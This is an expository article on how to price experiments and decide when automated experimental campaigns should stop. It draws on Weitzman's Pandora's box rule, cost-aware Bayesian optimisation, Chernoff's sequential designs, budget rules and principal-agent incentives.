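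Pandora has a set of closed boxes. Box $i$ holds an unknown reward $x_i$ with a known probability distribution, independent of the other boxes, and costs $c_i$ to open. She can stop at any time, but she keeps only the best reward she has found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation value $z_i$ (he calls it a reservation price). This is the sure reward that would make Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. Without delays or interest, it solves

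$$c_i = E[\max(x_i - z_i,\, 0)]$$

The right-hand side is the expected improvement over $z_i$, the average amount by which the box's reward exceeds $z_i$, counting zero when it doesn't. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once her best reward is at least as high as the reservation value of every closed box.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a new explanation of why this works, almost forty years after Weitzman's proof. Their argument trims each reward to its box's reservation value. By the equation above, the cost of opening a box equals the average amount trimmed off. If Pandora opens a box and always keeps its reward when it exceeds the reservation value, she therefore earns the trimmed reward on average, after subtracting the cost. She earns less if she sometimes leaves such a reward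 behind. So no plan can earn more on average than the largest trimmed reward. Weitzman's rule earns this much because it opens boxes from the highest reservation value to the lowest. A reward above its own box's reservation value is then also above the reservation value of every closed box, so Pandora stops searching and keeps it.

The rule can put first the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either of two processes, with an interest rate of 10% per period. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7, but the department should develop omega first, for an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 in the other order. Under Weitzman's formula for delayed rewards,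 omega's reservation value is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8. Omega goes first because it might save so much that the department would not need to develop alpha.

### From boxes to a stopping rule

The expected improvement from a box shrinks as the best reward so far grows, so Pandora's best reward is at least $z_i$ exactly when the expected improvement from box $i$ is no more than its cost $c_i$. The search therefore stops when no untried option's expected improvement exceeds its cost, after λ has put the two in the same unit.

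Unlike opening one of Weitzman's boxes, testing a real design changes the predictions for similar designs. Weitzman notes that his model leaves out learning across related options, binding time limits and uncertain costs. Xie and colleagues handle related designs by updating their predictive model after every result and recalculating all the expected improvements.

The result is still a one-step rule. This does no harm when the boxes are independent, but when designs are related, the rule assigns no value to a trial recipe that couldn't be the best, even if testing it would reveal a lot about the others.

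The guarantee limits how much a campaign spends on average. Each experiment chosen while the campaign runs has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost, so average spending after the first experiment can't exceed the average total improvement. Let $C$ be the cost of the first experiment, and let $U$ be the expected result of the best design in the whole space minus that of the first design. The average total improvement is at most $U$, so average spending is at most $U + C$.

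The paper has two versions with different main theorems. In the preprint, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) bound the expected spending by $U + C$. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they prove the same bound for the cost-adjusted regret, which is the spending plus the amount by which the best design found falls short of the best possible. This result is stronger because the shortfall is never negative, so the bound on spending follows from it.

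The theorem's bound on expected cost-adjusted regret, $U + C$, is also exactly the expected value for a system that stops after its first experiment. So if the model's probabilities are right, the rule does no worse on average than stopping after one experiment. A rule that always stopped there would also satisfy the bound, so evidence that campaigns run long enough has to come from empirical tests.

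### How the rule performed

Xie and colleagues paired four methods of choosing the next design with several stopping rules and scored each pair by its cost-adjusted regret. One test used LCBench, which holds the results of training 2,000 neural-network configurations on each of 35 datasets, with λ set to 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 per second. The pair that combined their stopping rule with choosing designs by reservation value ranked in the top three on 80%, 80% and 90% of the datasets with more than 10,000 examples, respectively, and on 60%, 63% and 74% of all 35 datasets.

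They also counted the trials that reached a cap of 200 evaluations before the stopping rule ended them. On six tasks with 50 trials each, their rule failed to stop 8 of the 300 trials. A rule that stops a trial when the upper and lower confidence bounds on the best result nearly meet failed to stop 288. That kind of rule is based on the quality of the solution and doesn't account for the cost of improving it.

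The weaker results on small datasets may come more from differences between validation and test data than from the stopping rule. The system chose configurations by their error on validation data but was scored on separate test data. On the 14 datasets where the rule did poorly, the 20 best configurations on validation data included, on average, only 36% of the 20 best on test data, compared with 84% on the other 21 datasets. On two image-recognition tasks from another benchmark, the rule stopped noticeably late at λ = 0.00001, which Xie and colleagues attribute to a model that fitted those tasks badly.

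Early in a campaign, the model changes so much with each result that the stopping signal is unreliable. Xie and colleagues therefore let no rule stop a trial during an initial period, which they set at 20 evaluations in the main experiments. That is a modest minimum for training runs on a computer, but for the \$100 assay it would commit the laboratory to spending \$2,000 before the price had any effect.

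### Choosing λ from a budget

Sometimes nobody can state an exchange rate, but somebody has set a budget $B$. Xie and colleagues turn their guarantee around to find a λ that respects it. With costs multiplied by λ, the bound on expected spending becomes $U + \lambda C$ in units of results. Dividing by λ gives $U/\lambda + C$ in the original units, and setting this equal to $B$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{U}{B - C}$$

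In one test, accuracy is measured in percentage points, $U$ is 50, and the budget after the first evaluation is 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. So $\lambda$ is 0.005 percentage points per second, and the system will spend up to 200 seconds per percentage point of expected gain.

The formula requires an estimate of $U$, the most the campaign could be expected to gain. Overestimating $U$ raises λ and shortens the campaign, while underestimating it removes the guarantee. Even with the right $U$, the formula tends to leave money unspent, because campaigns usually stop well before gaining everything they could.

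If the system underspends, Xie and colleagues suggest starting with this λ and halving it each time the rule would stop the campaign. The campaign then continues until the budget runs out, so the λ in the system's settings affects only which experiments it runs, not when it stops.

### Why information per dollar doesn't end a campaign

*Return on Experiment* (2026), a preprint on self-driving chemical laboratories, proposes dividing the information gained by the total cost, which seems to offer a way around λ. The information can be measured as a reduction in entropy or in the variance of the model's predictions, or as better predictions on data held back for testing. The costs include time, reagents, money, environmental impact, computing hours and the tokens that language models process. A laboratory can report a separate ratio for each resource, or weight the costs into one number. The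 preprint also requires evidence that the model's stated uncertainty is accurate before anyone interprets a ratio based on it.

The metric is useful for comparing experiments, and it counts negative results that rule something out. But a laboratory cannot use it to decide when to stop. Suppose assay A is expected to yield 0.05 nats for \$100 and assay B 0.01 nats for \$5. B ranks first, with 0.002 nats per dollar against A's 0.0005. If both become ten times as expensive, B still ranks first by the same factor, although running either may now be a waste of money. In *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) criticise expected improvement per unit cost, the standard ratio in Bayesian optimisation, for the same flaw. When all experiments cost the same, this ratio picks the same ones whether that cost is 0.0001 or 1,000,000.

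The laboratory has to add a threshold, λ, to determine when to stop. With λ set at 0.001 nats per dollar, only B is worth running at the original costs. After the tenfold increase, neither A nor B is worth running, so the campaign ends.

Even ranking options by their ratio of reward to cost can put them in the wrong order. In Weitzman's example, alpha's expected reward after interest is 4.7 times its cost and omega's is 2.0 times, so the ratio puts alpha first, although omega should come first. The 2024 paper cites a proof by Astudillo and colleagues that choosing by expected improvement per unit cost can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it keeps sampling cheap options of little value.

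### When a price and a budget are the same thing

Suppose a laboratory has a very long catalogue of candidate materials. Each has an independent 10% chance of working, and the first one that works is worth 1. At any price below 0.1 per test, testing stays worthwhile until a candidate works, which takes ten tests on average. At any price above 0.1, the laboratory tests nothing.

If the laboratory has an average budget of five tests per campaign, no price above or below 0.1 produces that average. At exactly 0.1, starting and not starting are equally good, so the laboratory can meet the budget by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to start each campaign.

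The 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues gives the general result for Pandora's boxes. For any average budget larger than the cost of the cheapest box, there is a λ that, with a suitable way of breaking ties, lets the system do at least as well as any other plan with that average budget. The coin breaks the ties here, and it also fills the gap in the earlier two-theory example, where the average number of tests jumped from zero to 2.75 as the price fell past 0.0364. Starting about 36% of campaigns at that price gives an average of one test across all campaigns.

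A hard cap works differently, because one campaign cannot use what another left unspent:

| Control on the catalogue search | Average tests | Chance of success | Most tests possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price below 0.1 | 10 | 100% | No limit |
| Average budget of 5 | 5 | 50% | No limit |
| Hard cap of 10 | 6.5 | 65% | 10 |
| Price below 0.1 and hard cap of 44 | 9.9 | 99% | 44 |

A laboratory that can afford an average of ten tests per campaign finds a working material every time if it pools the money across campaigns. If it instead caps each campaign at ten tests, it succeeds 65% of the time and uses an average of only 6.5 tests per campaign.

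The drawback of pooling is that a single campaign can cost far more than the average. Xie and colleagues use Markov's inequality to put an upper limit on this risk. If spending is never negative, the chance that it reaches $k$ times its average is at most $1/k$, so the chance of spending five times the bound on expected spending is at most 20%. Relying on the theorem alone, a laboratory would have to set aside twenty times the bound to be 95% sure of having enough money.

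The catalogue search is much less likely than that to overrun, with a 0.6% chance of needing fifty tests or more. But suppose each campaign screens one compound at negligible cost, one compound in five passes, and each that passes gets a study costing five times the budget. Average spending equals the budget, but one campaign in five spends five times the budget. If a single campaign of that size would bankrupt the laboratory, the laboratory needs a hard cap on spending.

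### Prices vs. quantities

Economists have studied the choice between a price and a cap in pollution control, where a government can tax emissions or limit them. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that the choice makes no difference when the regulator has full knowledge, because for the usual well-behaved cost and benefit curves, every limit has a tax that leads to the same emissions. The choice matters when the regulator doesn't know what cutting emissions will cost the polluter.

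Whoever sets the price of experiments has a similar problem. The system finds out during the campaign how much experiments are worth, but the price-setter has to choose beforehand. Let $v$ be the amount by which the value of the next experiment falls with each one run, and $h$ the amount by which its actual cost, including harm, rises. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the price-setter's error about the value of the next experiment. Treating experiments not run as the good to be produced, like clean air, turns Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price into

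$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 (v - h)}{2v^2}$$

A price does better when harm rises more slowly than value falls, and a cap does better when harm rises faster.

Suppose the $n$-th experiment is estimated to be worth \$40,000 minus \$1,000 times $n$, and this estimate is equally likely to be \$4,000 too high or \$4,000 too low. In both rows of the table, the best guess beforehand is to run ten experiments, which can be set by a price of \$30,000 per experiment or a cap of ten. Losses are relative to a campaign of the ideal length.

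| Rise in harm per experiment | Ideal length, low or high value | Length with the price | Average loss | Length with the cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$250 | 6.8 or 13.2 | 6 or 14 | \$400 | 10 | \$6,400 |
| \$3,000 | 9 or 11 | 6 or 14 | \$18,000 | 10 | \$2,000 |

With a price, the length of the campaign adjusts fully to what the system learns about the value of experiments, but not at all to the rising harm. This is nearly right when harm rises slowly. When harm rises steeply, as when a waste tank is close to overflowing, the length should barely change, whatever the experiments are worth.

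Weitzman's quantity is an order to produce an exact amount, while a cap is only an upper limit. In the table they give the same result because the system pays nothing for experiments under the cap and so runs to the limit. Combining a price with a cap can do better than either alone. In the steep case, a price of \$27,000 with a cap of eleven gives exactly nine experiments when their value is low and eleven when it is high. The fit is perfect only because the example allows just two values, but a fairly low price with a cap somewhat above the expected length is a sensible starting point whenever harm rises steeply. Weitzman acknowledges that more complicated instruments exist, but compares only a single price with a single quantity because both are simple and familiar.

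He also warns that prices can be "a disastrous choice" far more often than quantities. When $v$ is close to zero, a small error in the price greatly changes the campaign's length, so the formula puts a price at an enormous disadvantage. Long campaigns have such a small $v$. In the linear-Gaussian benchmark, where the $n$-th experiment gains about $1/(2n)$ nats, $v$ is about $1/(2n^2)$, or 0.02 nats after five experiments and 0.0002 after fifty. In a longer campaign, a smaller rise in harm is therefore enough to make a cap the better choice.

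Two other results carry over from Weitzman's paper. First, uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the choice between a price and a cap unless harm and value are correlated. If the most informative experiments also turn out to be the most dangerous, a price encourages the system to run more of them when the harm is greatest, which favours a cap. Second, the case for a price is stronger when many independent campaigns share the same source of harm, such as one waste system. A single price shifts experiments towards the campaigns that yield the most information, and the surprises in individual campaigns partly cancel out in the total.

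### Estimating the length before the start

When the length of a campaign depends on its results, simulation is the simplest way to predict it. The laboratory draws a possible truth from the system's own model, has the system run a simulated campaign against it at the chosen price, and records the number of experiments. Repeating this a thousand times shows the average length and how often a campaign runs much longer than that.

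For a search over designs, published campaigns offer a rough outside check. The review *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025) finds that the improvement self-driving labs report over a reference strategy consistently peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension (adjustable setting). With four settings, that is 40 to 80 experiments. If the simulated campaigns stop after six, the laboratory should check λ for a units mistake, then consider whether a search limited to six experiments is worth starting.

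The simulated lengths also help in choosing a cap. In the catalogue search, if the model is right, a cap of 44 tests would stop only about one campaign in a hundred before it succeeded. If the model is wrong and none of the candidates works, the system would still give each new candidate a 10% chance, because it treats the candidates as independent. At any price below 0.1, it would therefore test the whole catalogue unless the cap stopped it after 44 tests.

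## What a wrong price does and how to catch it

Entering λ on the wrong accuracy scale can set the price of every experiment a hundred times too low, and forgetting a cost can easily set it two or three times too low. When the benefit of another experiment declines slowly, even a small change in price moves the end of a campaign a long way, but when it declines quickly, a large error adds only a few experiments. The dollar examples below use an actual cost of \$100 per experiment and a price ten times too low or ten times too high.

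### Measuring a quantity, with results valued in nats

When the information gained grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$, as in the linear-Gaussian benchmark, a price ten times too low makes the campaign ten times as long.

To find the loss, let $c$ be the actual cost in nats, so that the right length is $1/(2c)$, and suppose the campaign is $k$ times too long. The extra experiments add $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln k$ nats of information. They cost $c$ each and there are $(k-1)/(2c)$ of them, so together they cost $\tfrac{1}{2}(k-1)$ nats. The loss is the difference:

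$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(k - 1 - \ln k)$$

The same formula works for campaigns that are too short. The loss is 3.35 nats at $k = 10$ and 0.70 nats at $k = 0.1$, so underpricing by a factor of ten loses almost five times as much as overpricing by the same factor. This is because the loss from running too long grows in proportion to the campaign's length, while the information lost by stopping early grows only with the logarithm of the length.

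The laboratory that values a nat at \$2,000 runs ten assays at the right price of 0.05 nats and gains 3.35 nats, for a net benefit of \$5,700. If the price is ten times too low, it runs a hundred assays and spends \$10,000 on results worth \$9,000, which is worse than running none. If the price is ten times too high, it runs one assay and still nets \$4,300.

Small errors in the price hardly matter. Setting it 20% too low loses about 0.013 nats, or \$27. But a units mistake that puts the price off by a factor of 100 loses 47 nats, or about \$94,000.

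The formula fails when the entered price exceeds the first experiment's gain, 2.203 nats in the benchmark, because the campaign then never starts. If the correct price is 0.25 nats and someone enters 2.5, the campaign's whole net benefit of 2.05 nats is lost, not the 0.70 the formula gives. This mistake is also harder to notice than an overrun because there are no results that could reveal it.

### Measuring a quantity, with results valued by squared error

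Many laboratories care about the size of the error itself. The expected squared error of an average of $n$ measurements is proportional to $1/n$. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, reviews procedures that search for the setting at which a response reaches a target level. Their variance also falls as $1/n$ under suitable conditions, although he notes that researchers have paid little attention to when to stop them.

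If the remaining error costs $K/n$ and each experiment costs $c$, the total is

$$\frac{K}{n} + cn$$

The total is smallest at $n = \sqrt{K/c}$, where the two terms are equal. A price ten times too low makes the campaign $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long as it should be. If the campaign is $r$ times the right length, the total is $\tfrac{1}{2}(r + 1/r)$ times its minimum. This factor is the same for $r$ and $1/r$, so a price ten times too low or ten times too high puts the total 74% above its minimum.

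For the same readings, the length of a campaign is much less sensitive to price when the laboratory values them by squared error than when it values them in nats. Each halving of the error is worth the same number of nats, but it reduces squared error by only a quarter as much as the previous halving, so the benefit of continuing runs out sooner.

### Choosing between a few theories

When the system is choosing between distinct theories, the relevant property of an experiment is how fast it separates them. Let $I$ be the average amount by which one result raises the log odds of the true theory against its rival, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A test that is right 74% of the time has $I = 0.5$ nats. $I$ is the same for every repetition, unlike the expected information gain, which shrinks as the system becomes more certain.

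Chernoff worked out in 1959 what happens as experiments become cheap, and his 1973 review summarises the result. The best rule continues until the probability of a wrong decision is roughly as small as the price, which takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/c)}{I}$$

experiments. Here $c$ must be a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. Chernoff himself points out that taking the logarithm of a cost in dollars makes no sense.

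Setting the price ten times too low adds $\ln 10 / I$ experiments, regardless of the campaign's length. At $I = 0.5$ nats per experiment, that is about 4.6 more experiments. Even the hundredfold units mistake adds only 9.2.

The loss follows from a short calculation. Count a wrong decision as a cost of 1. Reaching an error probability of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/I$ experiments, so the expected total cost is $\varepsilon + (c/I)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is smallest at $\varepsilon = c/I$. A system with a price of $m$ times the actual cost stops at $mc/I$ instead, and loses

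$$\frac{c}{I}(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

This has the same form as the loss for a continuous quantity, with the price ratio in place of the length ratio, so overpricing now does more damage. At 0.5 nats per experiment, a price ten times too low adds 4.6 experiments, but these also reduce errors, so the net loss is equivalent to 2.8 experiments. A price ten times too high saves 4.6 experiments but makes a wrong decision ten times as likely, for a net loss equivalent to 13.4 experiments.

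Exact figures for the 70% test support this. Suppose a wrong declaration costs \$10,000 and each test costs \$100. The best plan is to keep testing until the lead reaches four, which takes 9.3 tests on average. If the price is set ten times too low, the system waits for a lead of seven, and if it is set ten times too high, the system stops after one test.

| What the campaign does | Right length | Length if price is 10 times too low | Loss | Length if price is 10 times too high | Loss |
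|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures a quantity, at \$2,000 per nat | 10 | 100 | \$6,700 | 1 | \$1,400 |
| Measures a quantity, with error costing \$10,000/n | 10 | 31.6 | \$1,480 | 3.2 | \$1,480 |
| Chooses between two theories with the 70% test | 9.3 | 17.4 | \$510 | 1 | \$1,840 |

(The second row ignores rounding to whole experiments.)

This asymmetry helps in choosing a price when the actual cost is uncertain. A price that is too high is safer than one that is too low if the campaign measures a quantity and values results in nats, provided the price stays well below the gain from the first experiment. A price that is too low is safer if the campaign chooses between a few theories.

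A higher $I$ makes the length less sensitive to price. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares two sources of labels for a yes-or-no question. Each label from the crowd is right 75% of the time. Nine in ten labels from the expert pool are blank, and the rest are right 99.9% of the time. With exactly twenty labels, the crowd gives a wrong answer 0.9% of the time and the expert pool 6.1%. When the experimenter can choose when to stop and uses twenty labels on average, the expert pool does better, with an error rate of 0.0005% against 0.0017%, because its $I$ is higher (about 0.69 nats per label against 0.55). A tenfold price cut therefore adds about 3.3 labels with the expert pool and 4.2 with the crowd.

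With more than two theories, the rival that is hardest to rule out determines how long the campaign runs. If an experiment separates the true theory from its closest rival by only 0.05 nats, a price ten times too low adds 46 experiments instead of 4.6. In the extreme case, the theories form a continuum, as when the question is whether one drug works better than another and the difference could be arbitrarily small. Then $I$ approaches zero at the boundary and Chernoff's result no longer holds.

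The result is also rough for short campaigns. In simulations that Chernoff describes, his method of choosing experiments did worse than a simpler one based on entropy when the stopping rule allowed errors of about 5%. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) measures the gap between such theoretical limits and the actual cost of standard methods. For Wald's sequential test, the largest part of the gap usually comes from calculating the limit with the error rate the test guarantees instead of the one it achieves. Using the achieved rate brings the limit much closer to the measured cost. A laboratory that has run similar campaigns should therefore base its forecast on the error rates it has seen.

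### Why overstated gains act like a low price

A correct price gives the wrong length if the system overstates what experiments are worth. Suppose it multiplies every gain by $\beta$. Comparing $\beta G$ with $c$ gives the same answer as comparing $G$ with $c/\beta$, so the system stops exactly where it would with honest gains and a price $\beta$ times lower. This holds for forward-looking rules too. Li and Liu write it as

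$$W_c(\beta D) = \beta\, W_{c/\beta}(D)$$

where $W_c(D)$ is the best net value that the decision problem $D$ offers at price $c$, and $\beta D$ is the same problem with every payoff multiplied by $\beta$. A system that reports twice the true gain from each experiment thus has the same campaign length as one with half the price, and the loss formulas above apply unchanged. A system that understates future gains, like the one that learnt to stop too early in the pollution search, acts as if the price were too high.

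The equivalence holds only if the same factor applies to every gain. Overstating a test's accuracy is a different error, and it can shorten a campaign. Suppose the stakes are unchanged but the system treats the 70% test as 90% accurate. It stops at a lead of two, after 3.4 tests on average, and reports 98.8% confidence when it is right only 84.5% of the time.

### A model that leaves something out

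*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that a system that designs its own experiments relies on its model both to choose the experiment and to interpret the result. If the model is wrong, the system can predict a large gain and then record one that never happened.

Suppose the instrument in the linear-Gaussian benchmark has a fixed calibration error, with a standard deviation of 0.3, that the model leaves out. At the best setting, this adds an error of about 0.1 to the estimate of $\theta$ that repetition cannot remove. The model still predicts a gain of about $1/(2n)$ nats from the next reading, but the true gain is smaller by a factor of $1 + 0.09n$. The model therefore overstates the gain 1.9-fold after ten readings and tenfold after a hundred. At a price of 0.05 nats, the system runs ten experiments when the right number is about six. At 0.005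 nats, it runs a hundred when the right number is about 28. This kind of error is therefore worst in long campaigns, where the price is low.

Simulations confirm that wrong models lead to poor choices of experiments. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compared adaptive with random choice of experiments in linear regression, over 100 rounds and 1,000 simulated runs. Adaptive choice reduced prediction error faster when the assumed model had the right form, but when the form was wrong, the adaptively trained model predicted new cases worse than the one trained on randomly chosen experiments. This is evidence that predicted gains failed to arrive, but because the number of rounds was fixed, it can't show whether a wrong model makes campaigns run too long. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes systems that get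 stuck running similar experiments and collect poor data, which is closer to a runaway campaign. It explains that Bayesian methods account for uncertainty within the model but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

One remedy is to plan for the model being somewhat wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats design as a game in which nature picks the least informative truth within a set distance of the experimenter's model. A stopping rule could compare this worst-case gain with the price. But someone has to choose the distance. With no limit on it, the worst case is that the results are independent of the theories, so the worst-case gain is zero and no experiment is worth any positive price.

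### Noise counted as something to learn

A system can also count random variation as structure. Suppose a model gives every run its own offset, to allow for day-to-day differences, and counts information about each offset as a gain. If the offsets vary as much as the measurement noise, each run yields at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or 0.347 nats, about an offset that has no bearing on later runs. The credited gain never falls below this level, so a price below 0.347 nats never ends the campaign. For the laboratory above, every \$100 assay would appear to yield at least \$693 worth of information, however many assays had already been run.

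The remedy is to count only information about the quantity the campaign is meant to measure. The offsets can stay in the model, where they make its uncertainty more realistic, but information about them shouldn't count.

### A list of theories that keeps growing

Some systems can write new theories as well as test old ones, and these may never stop testing. Suppose a system with the 70% test would stop at a lead of three, but each time it reaches that lead, it adds a new rival that fits the past results equally well and gives it the same probability as the leader. The odds are then even again, and the next test is worth 0.082 nats, as at the start. The system keeps testing, and each round takes 6.4 tests on average.

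Such a campaign appears productive in its own records. The system records a gain of about 0.43 nats per round, or 4.3 nats after ten rounds. With a fixed list of theories, the average total could not exceed the initial 0.693 nats, so a total this high means something has been adding uncertainty back. If the system also subtracts the rise in uncertainty whenever it adds a theory, the net gain per round is zero.

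This argument rests on arithmetic, not on observations of a real system. A campaign sometimes needs new theories, because the original list may not contain the true one. A sensible compromise is to reserve some probability at the start for theories nobody has thought of, and to draw on that reserve when new ones are added. Once the reserve runs out, adding another theory starts a new campaign, which needs its own forecast and approval.

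### Forecast the length before the start

The simulated lengths described earlier also help check the price, if someone writes them down. For the 70% test with a lead of four, the forecast is an average of 9.3 tests, and about one campaign in twenty needs more than twenty tests. An operator who expected about ten tests but saw a forecast of seventeen would look for a mistake in the price before spending anything.

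The forecast comes from the system's own model, so it repeats any error in that model. Such an error becomes visible only if the campaign later overruns. An operator could therefore review any campaign that runs more than twenty tests. About one correctly priced campaign in twenty would trigger the review by chance, which is an acceptable rate of false alarms for catching the mispriced ones.

### Compare predicted gains with realised ones

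The obvious check is to compare the gain the system predicted with the fall in entropy it then reported. A single result can raise the entropy, so the operator should compare totals over many experiments.

This comparison can miss a broken model. In the linear-Gaussian benchmark, where the variance doesn't depend on the readings, reported and predicted gains would agree exactly even if the instrument returned random numbers.

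A better check is to have the system state the probability of each outcome before the experiment and then score these predictions. Once the system is nearly certain of theory A, about 70% of results should favour A. If only 55 of the next 100 do, the shortfall is more than three standard deviations, and either the test is weaker than modelled or A is wrong. Campaigns that stop after three or four tests are too short for this check, so the laboratory has to pool them. If the laboratory later learns the right answers, it can check whether decisions made with 98.8% confidence were right that often.

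A constant calibration error can pass even this test, because readings at a single setting agree with each other. Catching it requires a sample whose true value is known, or a second instrument. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes two measures that help. The first is the information gained or lost, relative to a true model, when the experimenter designs with a flawed one. Calculating it in practice requires a stand-in for the true model, such as a more detailed simulation. The second measure rates experiments by how well they would expose a failure of the model. Experiments that score well on the second may rank low on expected information gain, so the operator may have to schedule them separately.

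### Watch the spending per nat

A nat is worth \$2,000 to this laboratory, so the laboratory should pay no more than that for one. In the benchmark, information costs about \$1,900 per nat from the tenth assay and about \$2,100 from the eleventh.

The average cost per nat over the whole campaign is misleading because the first assays are so productive. If the campaign continues past ten assays, the average stays below \$2,000 per nat until the eighty-ninth. By the fiftieth, the average is only \$1,200, but the latest assay costs about \$9,900 per nat. The operator should therefore look at the last few experiments. When individual gains depend on chance, a moving average over the last five or ten experiments works better than the latest experiment alone.

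For a choice between theories, a more useful figure is the total cost of reaching a given accuracy. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2014), in *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop*, give it for experiments with different costs. When the permitted error probability is small, the lowest possible expected spending is approximately

$$\frac{\ln(1/\text{error})}{\text{evidence per dollar}}$$

where the evidence is $I$ against the closest rival, for the best mix of experiments. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) applies the same principle to Chernoff's method and proves that choosing by expected information per expected cost is optimal in this limit. The ratio determines which experiments to run, and the permitted error determines when to stop.

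If a test costs \$100 and has an $I$ of 0.5 nats, each nat of evidence costs \$200. Reaching an error of one in a thousand takes 6.9 nats, so the campaign should cost about \$1,400. If the campaign has already cost \$4,000 and the leading theory is still far from that level, the test is probably weaker than assumed in the model.

### Fix the dates for changing the price

Costs and stakes change during a campaign, so it makes sense to revise the price occasionally. The operator should schedule these reviews in advance, and early enough to affect the campaign. If an assay takes a quarter of a day, a correctly priced campaign of ten assays ends after two and a half days. If the price is ten times too low, the campaign runs a hundred assays and ends after 25 days, before a monthly review would take place. A better schedule puts the first review at the forecast length and later ones at fixed numbers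 of experiments.

At each review, the operator should update the price only if the facts have changed. If a new supplier halves the cost of the assay to \$50, the price should fall from 0.05 to 0.025 nats, and the right campaign length rises from ten assays to about twenty. If a check shows that the model overstates gains twofold, doubling the price is a reasonable stopgap until someone repairs the model. Past spending should not affect the price, because stopping does not recover it.

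### When a budget always gives way

A payer is right to ignore past spending when deciding whether to continue a campaign, but one who is known to decide this way can end up funding campaigns that should never have started. The economist János Kornai called this problem the soft budget constraint, an idea he developed from state-owned enterprises in socialist economies, which could make losses year after year without closing. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a funder's inability to hold an enterprise to a fixed budget.

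Maskin explains the mechanism with a model in which a bank lends to projects without knowing which are fast and which are slow. Fast projects repay the one round of funding they need, but slow projects don't repay the two they need. Suppose each round costs \$1,000, and a slow project returns \$1,500 if completed and nothing otherwise. Funding both rounds would lose \$500. But once the bank has spent the first \$1,000, spending another \$1,000 brings back \$1,500, so the bank pays. People with slow projects expect this and apply, although they wouldn't if they expected the bank to refuse the second round.

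In Maskin's model, splitting the money between two banks can solve the problem. The first bank can no longer afford the second round, and a second bank would take a share of the return. The first bank then has less reason to supervise the project closely, so the project is less likely to succeed, and the second bank may refuse to fund the rescue. Maskin calls the model too simplistic because it takes the number and size of the banks as given. He also notes that such models assume, without explaining why, that a bank cannot earn a reputation for toughness. Dewatripont and Roland (2000) likewise treat soft budgets as a problem of commitment once money has been sunk, and survey ways to harden them.

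A soft budget also weakens the effect of prices. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland explains that soft budgets made enterprises barely responsive to price changes. The same can happen to an automated campaign. Xie and colleagues suggest halving λ whenever the rule would stop, which is safe only because a fixed budget eventually ends the campaign. If the payer also renews the budget, the campaign can continue indefinitely.

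Repeated price cuts can be expensive even when each one looks modest. In the benchmark, halving the price doubles the campaign's length, from 10 assays to 20, then 40, then 80. Every doubling gains the same 0.347 nats, worth \$693, but the first costs \$1,000, the second \$2,000 and the third \$4,000. After three halvings, the laboratory has spent an extra \$7,000 on information worth about \$2,100.

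A correction differs from a concession in its reason and timing. A correction is made because of a new fact about costs, stakes or the model that would have changed the price at the start if anyone had known it then, and it can raise or lower the price. If a laboratory's records show that the price nearly always falls, and usually just as a campaign is about to stop, its budget is probably soft. The payer can test this by adding up the full cost of each extended campaign and asking how many would have been approved at that length from the beginning.

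## Who should set the price when the experimenter and the payer differ

Even when nobody has misjudged the science, a campaign can run too long if the payer keeps renewing the budget or if the party that decides when to stop bears only part of the cost. If that party receives only part of the benefit, the campaign may be too short. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal wants the work done and often pays for it, while the agent does the work and makes choices the principal can't fully control.

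Suppose the agent pays a share $s$ of each experiment's actual cost $c$ and receives a share $b$ of its value $G$. It stops when $bG$ falls to $sc$, or

$$G = \frac{s}{b}\, c$$

The agent therefore behaves as if the price were $s/b$ times the actual cost. The laboratory that values a nat at \$2,000 should run ten \$100 assays. An operator who gets full credit for the results but bears only the \$15 of staff time would run 67, at a loss of about \$3,800 relative to running ten. A contractor who pays for everything and receives a fifth of the benefit would run two, at a loss of about \$800. The campaign has the right length only when the agent's shares of the cost and the benefit are equal. The laboratory can make them equal by reimbursing 80% of the contractor's costs and by charging the operator's budget the full \$100 per assay.

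### Five candidates

| Candidate | What it knows best | What it gains from a longer campaign | What it gains from a shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Equipment, staff time and likely faults | More results and continued work | Free staff and machines |
| Funder | Other uses for the money and the worth of an answer | A better chance of a usable result | Money for other projects |
| Regulator | Hazards across many laboratories | Stronger evidence, which others pay for | Fewer accidents and earlier access to good products |
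| Supplier of compute or laboratory time | Its own costs and how busy it will be | More sales, if it has spare capacity | Room for other customers, if it is full |
| The system, through a learned cost model | Logged running times and materials | Whatever its objective rewards | Nothing, unless its objective subtracts a cost |

None of them knows the whole cost, and each has some reason to prefer the wrong length.

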